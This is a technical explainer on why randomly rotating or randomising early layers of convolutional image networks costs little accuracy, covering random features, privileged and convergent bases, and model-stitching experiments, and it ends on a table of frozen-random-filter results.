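# Why early layers of vision networks tolerate random rotation, and what random features show about how representations form

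## Neurons, rotations and random features

A convolutional neural network classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the output of the layer below, and each number is the activity of one artificial neuron. Researchers often study what such a network has learned by looking at its neurons one at a time, and they have found neurons that respond to edges at a certain angle or to curves. They assume that a single neuron is a sensible unit to study, but perhaps only the joint activity of a whole layer matters, and the neurons are one arbitrary way of describing it.

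In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) mixed the neurons of a trained layer in an image network with a random rotation, then retrained the layers above. The rotation by itself loses no information, yet accuracy fell. It fell least when they rotated the first layers, which random, untrained weights can also replace with little loss of accuracy in some experiments. Whether the two findings share a cause depends on what exactly a rotation destroys.

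### Inside a convolutional layer

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer works on small patches of that grid. A patch of 3×3 pixels holds 27 numbers, and a filter holds 27 weights, one for each number. The layer multiplies each number by its weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The sum is the pre-activation. The layer applies the same filter to every patch, and the results across the image form one channel. A layer with 64 filters has 64 channels, so its output is a grid with 64 numbers at each position, and the next layer takes its patches from that grid.

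Before reaching the next layer, each number passes through a nonlinear function, here ReLU, where relu(t) is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. Without a nonlinearity, any number of layers would reduce to a single linear map. Each first-layer neuron has a flat surface in input space where its pre-activation is zero. Its output is zero on one side of the surface and grows linearly on the other. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) uses these surfaces to bound how many linear pieces a network can have. Most of the explanations below rely on these surfaces, or creases.

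If x is the list of numbers in one patch and the filters are the rows of a matrix W, the pre-activations are Wx + b and the output is relu(Wx + b).

"Early" layers are the ones nearest the image, where each neuron depends on only a few pixels. The word refers to a layer's position in the network, not to time in training. Freezing a layer means holding its weights fixed while other layers are trained. If someone freezes the first two layers and retrains the rest, the frozen layers become fixed preprocessing, and the layers above them can use only the output they produce.

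### Rotating a layer

The basis of a layer is the set of axes along which its activity is described, with one axis per neuron or, in a convolutional layer, one per channel. If a convolutional layer has 64 channels, its activity at each position of the image is a point in a 64-dimensional space. A value of 0.8 in channel 17 is that point's coordinate on the seventeenth axis.

A random rotation multiplies this point by a random orthonormal matrix O, a square matrix whose rows are perpendicular to each other and of length one. (Strictly, such a matrix may also include a reflection, which makes no difference here.) Since O<sup>T</sup>O is the identity, the rotation preserves all lengths and distances, so two images that were close in the layer's activity stay exactly as close. But the meaning of each coordinate changes, because every new channel is a weighted sum of all 64 old ones.

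Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, generate a random rotation O by filling a matrix with independent normal random numbers and using the QR decomposition to turn its columns into perpendicular unit vectors. They apply the same O to the channels at every position, without mixing neighbouring pixels, so the rotation is a pointwise (1×1) convolution. Because O(Wx + b) = (OW)x + Ob, it needs no extra layer, and one can replace the weights W with OW and the biases b with Ob.

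### What the layer above can undo

Take a network with two layers and no ReLU, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Rotate its first layer, so that the activity becomes OW₁x. The second layer can cancel this completely by changing its own weights from W₂ to W₂O⁻¹, because

W₂O⁻¹ · OW₁x = W₂W₁x.

Brown and colleagues start with a linear network. Its first layer could be in any basis and the output would be the same, so there is no point in asking what a single neuron in that layer stands for.

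With a ReLU between the layers, the effect of a rotation O depends on where it is applied. If O comes after the ReLU, the next layer's weights can still cancel it, since W₂O⁻¹ · O relu(W₁x) is the original function. If O comes before the ReLU, on the pre-activations, the layer outputs relu(OW₁x). Putting O⁻¹ in the next layer's weights then no longer cancels O in general, because the ReLU between them acts on each axis separately.

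A random rotation moves the neurons' creases, which prevents an exact repair. The original neuron j has a crease where its own pre-activation is zero, while each rotated neuron has one where a blend of the old pre-activations is zero. A weighted sum of the rotated neurons can bend only where one of them bends, so rebuilding neuron j exactly would require one of them to have its crease in the same place as neuron j's. For a random rotation, the probability of that is zero. Godfrey and colleagues prove more generally that the only invertible mixings that can be moved from before ReLU to after it are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. For the smooth sigmoid function, only reordering works.

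The theorem shows only that the next layer's weights cannot exactly correct for a rotation on all possible inputs. Retraining usually changes every layer above the rotation, and the network only has to be right about photographs. So the theorem guarantees that a rotation has some effect, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy is lost. In Godfrey and colleagues' tests on a small image network, random rotations reduced accuracy clearly more than reorderings with rescaling did.

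### Two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons with pre-activations x₁ and x₂, and the layer above needs relu(x₁). In the original basis, the layer above can use the first neuron's output and ignore the second.

Now rotate the pre-activations by 45 degrees. The two neurons become

a = relu((x₁ − x₂)/√2) and b = relu((x₁ + x₂)/√2),

and the layer above has to find weights u and v such that ua + vb is as near as possible to relu(x₁). Two inputs are enough to fix both weights:

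| Input (x₁, x₂) | a | b | Target relu(x₁) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | √2 | 1 | v = 1/√2 |
| (1, −1) | √2 | 0 | 1 | u = 1/√2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/√2 | 0 | output is 0.5 |

For the third input, the readout gives 0.5 instead of the target 0, and it has no free weights left to correct the error. Adding a bias to the readout does not help, because both neurons output 0 at the input (0, 0), where the target is also 0, so the bias must be 0.

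Without the ReLUs, these weights would return x₁ exactly, as expected from the linear argument. With the ReLUs, the output is still correct on half the plane. Where x₁ is larger than |x₂|, both neurons are on and the x₂ terms cancel, leaving x₁. Where x₁ is below −|x₂|, both neurons are off and the target is also 0. The errors occur in the other two quarters of the plane, where one neuron is on and the other is off.

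The damage is moderate if we look for the best overall compromise instead of insisting on those two inputs. For inputs from a standard normal distribution, the best u and v leave about 13 per cent of the target's mean square unexplained. With eight ReLU neurons at evenly spaced angles, and the direction of x₁ halfway between two of them, this falls to less than 1 per cent. None of the eight has its crease in the right place, but enough of them have creases nearby that their combination approximates the target well.

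More neurons also help preserve information that ReLU would otherwise discard. In the example, every input with x₁ below −|x₂| gives (0, 0), so later layers can't distinguish those inputs. Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, works out how wide a layer with independent Gaussian weights and no bias must be to give every input a different output. Two neurons per input dimension would give a typical input about enough active neurons, since about half are on, but the layer needs more because some inputs activate fewer than half. In the limit of large layers there is a sharp threshold, which is provably at least 4 and below 7 neurons per input dimension, and numerically near 6.7. Designed weights need only two, since relu(x) − relu(−x) = x. The figure doesn't carry over directly to convolutional layers, which reuse their filters at every position, but it gives an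 idea of how much extra width random weights require.

### Random features

The eight neurons did useful work without anyone having trained them. Random features take this idea further. One draws the weights of a layer at random, never trains them, and fits only what comes after. In the simplest version the prediction is

f(x) = u₁ relu(w₁·x + b₁) + … + u<sub>r</sub> relu(w<sub>r</sub>·x + b<sub>r</sub>),

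with random w's and b's, and training adjusts only the readout weights u. The layer is a fixed nonlinear expansion of the input. A function such as |x₁| is out of reach for any linear readout of x itself, yet it is the plain sum of relu(x₁) and relu(−x₁), and a large random collection will contain neurons close enough to those two. Fitting the readout is meanwhile as easy as fitting any linear model. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, trace the heuristic back to the random connections in Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a learning machine of the 1950s.

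In *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features*, Sun and Gilbert (2018) prove a universality theorem, which shows that in principle enough random ReLU features can approximate the target function. How many are enough depends on the target. For functions that are themselves well-behaved averages over random neurons, Yehudai and Shamir show that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the number of random features. They also show that when the target is a single ReLU neuron on d Gaussian inputs, with weights that grow polynomially in d, random features reach even a modest accuracy only if their number, or the size of the readout weights, is exponential in d. Ordinary gradient training of one neuron handles the same kind of problem easily. Random features do badly here because they are chosen without regard to the target, and in a high-dimensional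 space almost none of them point in nearly the same direction as the target neuron's weights.

The theorem is a worst-case result about unusually steep neurons and a linear readout. A random early layer in an image network, by contrast, works on small patches and has many trained layers above it. The theorem is a good reason not to expect random features to work everywhere, but it does not settle whether they work for the first layer of an image network.

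### Why a random layer has no axes to lose

Suppose that every weight in W is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Rotate the layer, so that the weight from input j to neuron i becomes

(OW)<sub>ij</sub> = O<sub>i1</sub>W<sub>1j</sub> + O<sub>i2</sub>W<sub>2j</sub> + …

Each entry in row i of OW is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal, and its variance is σ² times the sum of the squares in row i of O. That row has length one, so the variance is still σ². The weights of different neurons stay uncorrelated because the rows of O are perpendicular, and uncorrelated jointly normal variables are independent. OW therefore has the same distribution as W.

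A rotated random layer is just another random layer. It computes a different function, so layers already trained on the original would have to adapt. But if the layers above are trained from scratch in both cases, there is no reason to expect the rotated layer to give better or worse results than the original. A trained layer is different because its weights are not an independent Gaussian draw. Rotating it preserves the covariance of the weights but can destroy whatever training put into the individual neurons.

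The symmetry is exact only for Gaussian weights. Many networks start from other distributions, such as the uniform one Yehudai and Shamir use in their positive result. Rotating uniform weights changes their distribution a little, but each new weight is a sum of many small independent terms, so in a wide layer it is close to Gaussian.

### Privileged and convergent bases

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when something about the network makes its axes special. Its example of a non-privileged basis is that of a word embedding, a table that assigns each word a list of numbers. Multiplying the whole table by any invertible matrix and putting the inverse into the next layer's weights gives an identical model. An activation function such as ReLU breaks that symmetry. It makes features more likely to line up with single neurons, but a neuron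 in a privileged basis may still respond to several unrelated things.

Later work supports the idea that the activation function is responsible. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested activation functions that single out directions other than the usual neuron axes, and found that after training, activity clustered around the new directions rather than the old ones. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) removes the special axes altogether by using activation functions that commute with rotations, such as one that rescales the whole vector according to its length. With such a function, the next layer could undo a rotation just as in the linear case. The activation function may not be the only influence. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) lists the optimiser and the pattern of connections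 between neurons as other candidates.

A basis is convergent if independently trained networks all arrive at it, up to the order of the neurons. That order is arbitrary because applying ReLU before or after reordering gives the same result. Convergence is a stronger condition than privilege, so a privileged basis need not be convergent. For example, one network might sort handwritten digits with neurons for strokes, and another with neurons for closed loops and line ends. A random rotation would harm both, yet no neuron in one would have a counterpart in the other. Brown and colleagues conclude that an arbitrary basis does not work in real image networks, but that networks trained from different random starting weights do not settle on the same basis, even when they are very wide.

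## The experiment that rotated a trained vision network layer by layer

The claim that an arbitrary basis does not work rests on a short experiment that Brown and colleagues presented as a poster at a 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning workshop. Separately trained networks arrive at different bases, so perhaps any basis would work, as in a linear network. Brown and colleagues rotated a trained vision network to test whether retraining can cancel a rotation when there are ReLUs between the layers.

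### The procedure

The network was a Myrtle CNN, a small convolutional design. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, describe its five layers. Four of them consist of a convolution, batch normalisation (which brings each channel to a standard mean and spread), ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps only a channel's largest value in each small window of the image). The fifth is a fully connected layer that turns the result into a score for each class. Brown and colleagues trained such a network to 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. Then they worked upwards from the image:

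1. Draw a random orthonormal matrix O₁ and multiply the pre-activations of layer 1 by it.
2. Freeze the rotated layer and retrain all the layers above it on the same training images.
3. Draw a new matrix O₂ and multiply the pre-activations of layer 2 by it. Freeze layers 1 and 2 and retrain the rest.
4. Carry on in the same way up the network.

Layer 2 has already adapted to the rotated layer 1 before it is rotated itself. Training has had a chance to find good weights for layer 2 given the layer below, and the rotation then disrupts only how those weights align with the neurons.

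The rotation has to come before the ReLU, because the next layer could cancel a rotation that comes after it. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms this in a network with 16 hidden neurons, where the next layer's weights cancel a rotation after the ReLU to machine precision.

Brown and colleagues added two comparisons. In one, they gave the first l layers random weights, drawn from the distribution used at initialization, and trained only the layers above. In the other, they rotated one layer at a time instead of the first l layers together. Godfrey and colleagues had run a single-layer test on a Myrtle CNN a year earlier, and they described more explicitly what they froze.

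| Test | What happens to the weights | Frozen | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive rotation, Brown and colleagues | Rotation of layers 1 to l, one after another | Layers 1 to l | Layers above l |
| Random features, Brown and colleagues | Random weights in layers 1 to l | Layers 1 to l | Layers above l |
| Single layer, Brown and colleagues | Rotation of layer l only | Layer l | Layers above l; unclear for those below |
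| Single layer, Godfrey and colleagues | Rotation of layer l only | Layers 1 to l | Layers above l |

### What happened to the error

The 2023 paper plots its results as curves and gives no table of values. Retraining did not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell significantly. The error grew as the rotations moved up the network, and the increase was similar to that from random features, which Brown and colleagues describe as "not training the layers at all". Rotating a single layer also raised the error significantly, and more so for deeper layers. They describe the first few layers as "relatively more resistant to random rotations" than deeper ones, but don't claim that rotating layer 1 has no effect on accuracy.

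A rotation scrambles the input that the upper layers were trained on, and gradient descent could fail to find a repair during retraining even if one existed. The 2023 paper has no control for this possibility, but the 2022 test does. Godfrey and colleagues trained their network for 50 epochs (passes through the training images), changed one layer, froze everything up to and including it, and trained the rest for another 50. They compared random rotations with a control, the reorderings and rescalings that the next layer can cancel exactly. The control changes also scramble the next layer's input, but over ten trials they reduced accuracy much less. Retraining could therefore find a repair, at least approximately, when an exact one existed, so most of the extra damage from a rotation comes from the mismatch with the ReLU.

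The networks in that test started from about 87 per cent accuracy, while the Myrtle CNNs that Godfrey and colleagues used elsewhere in the paper reached about 91 per cent, so the second 50 epochs may have improved the upper layers for reasons unrelated to the rotation. If so, the measured drop in accuracy understates the real one, though the comparison between rotations and reorderings still holds.

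The resemblance to random features is the more surprising result, because a rotated layer keeps much more of its training than a random layer does. If W holds the trained weights, then

(OW)<sup>T</sup>(OW) = W<sup>T</sup>O<sup>T</sup>OW = W<sup>T</sup>W,

so the rotated layer still amplifies the same input directions by the same amounts. A random layer has none of this. If the learned amplification were most of what a layer contributes, the rotated layers should have done clearly better than the random ones.

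We can learn little about layer 1 from this resemblance, though. If trained and random weights give nearly the same accuracy there, a rotated layer has hardly any room to differ from either. In the deeper layers, random weights hurt accuracy, so rotated layers could have done better than random ones, but by the paper's description they did not do much better. The description "similar" comes from comparing two curves for one small network, so the rotated layers could still have a modest advantage.

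### Why a replaceable layer should tolerate rotation

Let E<sub>trained</sub>, E<sub>rotated</sub> and E<sub>random</sub> be the error after retraining the upper layers on top of a trained layer, a rotated copy of it, and a random layer. Suppose that the rotated copy is no worse than the random layer, so that E<sub>rotated</sub> ≤ E<sub>random</sub>. Then

E<sub>rotated</sub> − E<sub>trained</sub> ≤ E<sub>random</sub> − E<sub>trained</sub>.

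The left side is the performance lost when a layer is rotated, and the right side is the performance lost when random weights replace it. If replacing a layer with random weights does little harm, rotating it can also do little harm, because a trained layer that is no better than a random one has nothing useful in its axes for the rotation to destroy.

The supposition is plausible but not guaranteed. Training might concentrate a layer's weights on a few input directions and set the neurons' axes to make good use of them. A rotated copy would then keep the narrow set of directions but lose the well-chosen axes, and a random layer that responds to all input directions could perform better.

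There is a hint of this in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026), which studied how much of its input a layer passes on. The study gave random layers one property of trained layers at a time. When given the trained singular values, which measure how strongly a layer amplifies its different input directions, the random layers passed on slightly less of their input in all 13 networks. Copying the trained singular vectors usually had the opposite effect. A rotated layer keeps both the trained singular values and the trained input directions, so the supposition could be slightly wrong for either rotated or random layers. The similar curves for the two suggest that it was not badly wrong in the Myrtle CNN.

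A layer can tolerate rotation and still have learned a great deal. Suppose a layer receives 1,000 numbers of equal variance, of which only ten matter for the task. Through training, its 100 neurons have learned to ignore the other 990, and their weights on the ten useful numbers point in many different directions. After a rotation, each new neuron is a blend of the original ones, so it still reads only the ten useful numbers. With 100 neurons covering ten dimensions, the next layer still gets enough information, and the rotation does almost no harm. Random weights would do much worse, because the useful numbers would account for only about 1 per cent of the variance in each neuron's pre-activation.

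This is why it helps to run both tests on the same layer. If rotating a layer hurt performance only a little but replacing it hurt performance a lot, that would suggest the layer had learned something that does not depend on the axes. In the first layers of the Myrtle CNN, both changes appear to do relatively little harm, which is evidence against much learning of this kind.

A layer may have learned something even if replacing it barely lowers accuracy, because other layers can compensate if they are free to change. For example, if layer 1 normally detects edges and someone replaces it with random filters, layer 2 may learn to build edge detectors from the random filters' outputs. Accuracy would then hardly change, even though the original layer 1 detected edges.

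### What else could make deeper layers look fragile

The inequality explains why the two kinds of tolerance occur together, but not why both decline with depth. The natural reading is that deeper layers have learned more that depends on their particular neurons, but several aspects of the experiment could produce the same trend.

In the successive version, damage accumulates, so the result for layer 3 includes the rotations of layers 1 and 2. The curve would climb steadily even if every layer were equally sensitive and each rotation added the same amount of error. Isolating one layer's effect would require comparing the steps between successive points. Even those steps are an imperfect measure, because layer 3 has been retrained on the output of two rotated layers and may differ from the original. The random-feature curve has the same problem, since it also covers a growing stack of layers.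 Accumulation can't explain the single-layer result, where each network has only one rotation.

The deeper the rotation, the fewer layers are left to repair it. After a rotation of layer 1, three convolutional layers and the classifier can adapt, and the convolutional layers can build new creases with their own ReLUs. After a rotation of layer 4, only the classifier can adapt. Like the readout in the two-neuron example, it can only take weighted sums of the creases it is given.

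Bansal and colleagues froze the lower layers of an untrained 164-layer network, then reinitialised and trained the layers above. They found that this kind of test can fail to distinguish a random network from a trained one, because the frozen layers hardly matter when enough layers above them are trained. This effect alone could produce the depth trend in the successive version of the experiment, and also in the single-layer version if the lower layers stay frozen.

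Repair capacity probably doesn't fully explain the effect of depth, at least for random features. In their main method, called stitching, Bansal and colleagues keep both the lower and upper layers fixed and train only a pointwise convolution (with batch normalisation around it) where the two parts meet, so the capacity for repair is roughly the same at every depth. When they joined the bottom of an untrained 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) to the top of a trained one, the penalty was low for the first layers and high for later ones. Repair capacity can't explain that difference, but accumulation still might, since all the layers below the join are random.

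How much the repair problem affects the 2023 single-layer test depends on which layers were trainable, and the paper doesn't make this clear. Brown and colleagues write that they "only freeze one layer at a time". Perhaps they also kept the layers below the rotation fixed, as in the 2022 test. Taken literally, though, the phrase means that every layer except the rotated one was trainable. Four layers could then adapt wherever the rotation was, and the ones below it could change what they send into the rotated filters. On that reading, the increase in error with depth would be better evidence of a real difference between layers.

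The shape of the network matters too. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, used a Myrtle CNN whose number of channels doubles from each convolutional layer to the next, with 64 in the first. Two of the three also worked on the rotation paper, so it is likely, though not certain, that its network had the same proportions. With 3×3 filters, they work out as follows:

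| Layer | Numbers in one input patch | Channels | Channels per input number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 64 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 576 | 128 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1,152 | 256 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 2,304 | 512 | 0.22 |

Only the first layer has more outputs than inputs. Its 64 pre-activations vary in at most 27 dimensions, so the neurons that stay active after ReLU may be enough to describe the patch, whatever the rotation. In layer 2 the pre-activations can vary in all 128 dimensions, so there are no spare neurons, and when ReLU switches one off, the exact value of its pre-activation is lost at that position. Training can arrange the neurons so that the lost values are ones the classifier doesn't need, but a random rotation undoes that arrangement. Max-pooling also treats each channel separately, and it may not affect all layers equally.

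Spiridonov and colleagues measured the loss of information directly in nine networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For each layer, they fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the layer's input patches from its output, and recorded the share of the variance it recovered. Among layers with filters larger than 1×1, this share fell from almost 100 per cent in the first layer to between 10 and 40 per cent in the last in seven of the nine networks. In two further networks trained on CIFAR-10, the shares for trained and random weights were similar across depth. So even a random first layer preserves nearly all the information it receives, and a deep layer loses a lot whether or not it is trained.

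Compression seems to cause the loss more than depth itself does. Spiridonov and colleagues counted how many principal components (independent directions of variation) make up 98 per cent of the variance in a layer's input, and divided that count by the number of channels. This ratio predicted the loss better than the layer's nominal size did. Four layers of a ResNet-50 with identical shapes had ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and the decoder recovered 52, 85, 52 and 38 per cent respectively. In the same network, pointwise layers that expand the number of channels passed on almost everything at any depth.

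Their measure counts all variation in the input equally, while a classifier needs only some of it, so these figures can't be converted into accuracy. They do suggest a better version of the rotation experiment, which would rotate an expanding layer deep in a network and a compressing layer near its start. If the expanding layer were the more tolerant one, the tolerance of the Myrtle CNN's first layer would come mainly from its width rather than its closeness to the image. Along with the shrinking number of layers above, width is the most serious rival explanation, because it applies to both the successive and the single-layer test.

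The experiment used one small network and one small dataset, which limits what we can infer from the depth trend about other networks, although it can't produce the trend itself. The network has only four convolutional layers, so "the first few" are already half of them. In a network with 50 layers, the tolerant part might be the first two layers or the first twenty.

### Extensions and relatives

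Nobody appears to have published a replication between 2024 and 2026 that rotates, freezes and retrains an image network in this way. The test would need some redesign for modern networks. Most have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so many layers share one set of axes. Godfrey and colleagues note that layers joined in this way must all undergo the same change of basis for the network to keep computing the same function. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) makes the same point about a shared residual basis. Rotating a single layer of such a network would misalign its axes with those of the other layers, and an experimenter would have to separate the resulting damage from the damage at the ReLU.

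The most closely related experiment used transformers, the networks behind language models. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream, which has no nonlinear function acting on each axis. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied why these axes are nevertheless special in practice. They provisionally attributed this to the Adam optimiser, which scales its updates separately for each dimension. According to Brown and colleagues, that study used a procedure similar to theirs and showed that transformers can learn a residual stream in a rotated basis. This fits the idea that the ReLU is why rotation harms the image network.

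In more recent work, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues rotated networks without retraining them. They paired each neuron of one language model with the best-matching neuron of another and measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. They also gave a much lower correlation than the best rotation the researchers could find. The result is evidence that the axes are not arbitrary, but a correlation between neurons doesn't measure how much accuracy a network would lose with other axes.

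The 2022 and 2023 tests remain the main evidence for image networks, and at least three accounts of early layers are compatible with rotation doing little harm. An early layer may only need to mix the image richly, so a rotation would replace one good mixture with another. Individual early neurons may instead carry learned meaning that later layers can largely reconstruct. This would fit the finding in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) that neurons in separately trained image networks match less well the further one network is rotated. Or training may set the covariance of the early weights, which a rotation preserves, and leave everything else about them random.

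## The view that early layers only need to mix the image richly

Perhaps an early layer only needs to give the layers above it enough different measurements of each patch. The exact measurements would matter little, since later layers can recombine them into whatever the task needs. Random weights would then work nearly as well as trained ones, because they also produce varied measurements. The first evidence for this idea appeared before deep networks dominated image recognition.

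### Random filters with pooling

In *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) built classifiers from convolution, rectification (which discards the sign of each response) and pooling. With a single layer of random filters and a linear classifier on top, they reached 53 per cent on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 object categories. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), who set out to explain this result in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, report that training the filters raised the score only to 54.2 per cent. A shortage of data may partly explain the small gain. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2016, written in 2011) ties the random-filter result to datasets with very few labels, where training has less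 chance to improve on a random start.

Saxe and colleagues looked for a reason in the architecture. They analysed a unit that applies one filter at every position of a patch, squares the responses and adds them up, and worked out which input of a given total strength makes the sum largest. For any filter, even a random one, that input is a sinusoid, a regular pattern of stripes.

To see why, describe the input x and the filter f by how much of each striped pattern, or frequency, they contain. Sliding the filter over the input multiplies the two frequency by frequency, so up to a constant the sum of squares is

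|f̂₁|²|x̂₁|² + |f̂₂|²|x̂₂|² + …,

where f̂<sub>k</sub> and x̂<sub>k</sub> are the amounts of the k-th frequency. The |x̂|² terms have a fixed total, so the best input puts everything into the frequency that is strongest in the filter. The position of the stripes doesn't appear in the sum, so shifting them changes nothing. Even a random filter therefore produces a unit that prefers one frequency and ignores small shifts, and both properties help in recognising objects. The result is exact if the filter wraps around the edges of the patch. Without wrapping, the best sinusoid falls short of the maximum by at most a constant divided by the width of the patch.

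The theorem holds for any filter, so it also covers the blends of trained filters that a rotation produces. It doesn't guarantee that the preferred frequencies are useful, and it applies to squaring and adding, which is a different operation from ReLU with max-pooling.

Saxe and colleagues compared 11 convolutional architectures with versions that used a different random filter at each position. The convolutional versions did better by an average of 3.8 percentage points on greyscale images from NORB, a set of photographs of toys, and by 1.5 points on greyscale CIFAR-10. Accuracy was the same whether the random weights came from a uniform, Laplacian or Gaussian distribution, as long as the distribution was centred on zero. So the exact rotational symmetry of Gaussian weights doesn't seem to matter much in practice.

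Training still improved every architecture they tried. On greyscale CIFAR-10, the best trained network reached 59.5 per cent accuracy, against 53.2 for the best random one. This is a hard test for random filters, because the linear classifier above them can't build new nonlinear features from their output. Even so, many trained networks did worse than random networks with better filter and pooling sizes. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011) similarly concludes that simple factors such as the number of hidden units may matter more than the learning algorithm. We would expect this on the mixing view, because a rich mixture needs many units.

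### An untrained bottom under a trained top

For modern networks, Brown and colleagues rely on a stitching experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who used a small trained layer to join the bottom of an untrained ResNet-18 to a trained top. The combined network worked well if the join came early and badly if it came late. The experiment was a control to check that the joining layer could not learn the task by itself, and the poor results at later joins reassured them. The good results at early joins could mean that early layers behave much like random ones, or that the method is unreliable there. To find out which, Bansal and colleagues compared the same layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that involves no training.

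CKA compares how two layers arrange the same set of images. If A and B hold the activity of the two layers, with one row per image and each column centred on zero, linear CKA is

‖B<sup>T</sup>A‖² / (‖A<sup>T</sup>A‖ · ‖B<sup>T</sup>B‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the two arrangements agree up to rotation and overall scale. Setting B = AO for a rotation O gives exactly 1, so CKA can't detect a change of axes. It can detect whether a random layer keeps the same images close together as a trained layer does. In the early layers CKA was high, in agreement with the stitching result. The two measures often disagreed in the paper's other comparisons, so their agreement here was not a foregone conclusion.

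Stitching avoids retraining the whole top, but even a stitch can compensate for a lot at the first layer. In the ResNet-18 used by Bansal and colleagues, the first layer has 1,728 weights (64 filters with 27 weights each), while a pointwise convolution from 64 channels to 64 has 4,096. The stitch therefore has more than twice as many trainable weights as the layer whose loss it must compensate for. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, also found that some early joins to an untrained network worked well, which they attributed to the stitch easily undoing what the random layers had done.

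If a stitch can undo a random layer, the layer must have kept the information that the upper layers need, which is all an early layer has to do according to the mixing view. But this doesn't show that the filters in the trained layer it replaced were also arbitrary, since the stitch may have rebuilt carefully chosen ones.

Hernandez and colleagues also doubt that a successful stitch shows two layers to be similar. They trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and joined every block of each network to every block of the others. A layer worked well in place of any layer at the same relative depth or earlier, even when the two were far apart, though the researchers had expected it to fit only near its own depth. They suspect that the stitch produces some other input that leads the upper layers to the right answer, rather than reproducing the activity those layers normally receive. The differences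 they measured between the stitch's output and that normal activity were too small to settle the matter.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024) give this suspicion more support in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, then checked whether each similarity measure could match a layer in one network to the corresponding layer in another. A stitch trained on the classification task picked the right layer 35 per cent of the time, and linear CKA 96 per cent. Within a single network, where the most similar layer should be the layer itself, the trained stitch picked it only 64 per cent of the time. Each stitch started from a solution that matched the expected activity as closely as possible, and that solution picked the right layer within a single network every time, so training on the task must have made the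 results worse. They argue that it does so by producing activity unlike anything the upper layers normally receive.

The CKA result is therefore better evidence that trained early layers resemble random ones than the low stitching penalty is. But directions with high variance dominate the CKA score. Two early layers could score highly because both preserve the broad light and dark areas of an image, even if only one of them picks out a faint texture that matters for the task.

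### Building any filter out of random ones

A pointwise convolution can turn random filters into useful ones, and a small example shows how. Suppose that filters cover only two neighbouring pixels, and that a layer has the random filters (2, 1) and (1, 3). A simple edge detector would subtract one pixel from the other, with weights (1, −1). Neither random filter does this, but

0.8 × (2, 1) − 0.6 × (1, 3) = (1, −1),

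so a pointwise convolution with weights 0.8 and −0.6 gives exactly the edge detector's output. Any other two-pixel filter is within reach in the same way, because the two random filters are not multiples of each other. A 3×3 filter on one channel has nine weights, so nine linearly independent filters are enough to build all the others, and nine filters drawn at random from a continuous distribution are independent with probability one. On a colour image, with three channels, it takes 27.

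Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) proved the general version in *The Power of Linear Combinations*. A spatial convolution (one with filters larger than 1×1) followed directly by a pointwise convolution is equivalent to a single spatial convolution whose filters are linear combinations of the original ones. They then trained standard networks with every spatial filter frozen at its random starting value and everything else trainable.

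The loss in accuracy depended on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, networks whose blocks have a pointwise convolution after the spatial one, such as ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2, lost 1.6 to 1.9 points. Networks without these pointwise layers, like ResNet-18, lost at least 16 points. On ImageNet, the networks with pointwise layers lost 3.21 to 8.19 points, while ResNet-18 lost 35.34.

These networks differ in more than their pointwise layers, so Gavrikov and Keuper also added pointwise layers to networks that had none. They replaced each spatial convolution with a larger one, containing E times as many filters, and followed it with a pointwise convolution that brought the number of channels back down. With no ReLU between the two, the pair can compute nothing that a single trained convolution could not. They tested this on ImageNet with ResNet-18d, a variant of ResNet-18, with one run per setting:

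| Added pointwise layers | Accuracy with frozen random filters (%) | Accuracy with trained filters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.85 | 72.60 |
| E = 1 | 61.28 | 71.82 |
| E = 8 | 71.30 | 71.88 |
| E = 64 | 72.46 | 71.94 |
| E = 128 | 72.31 | Not completed (too little memory) |

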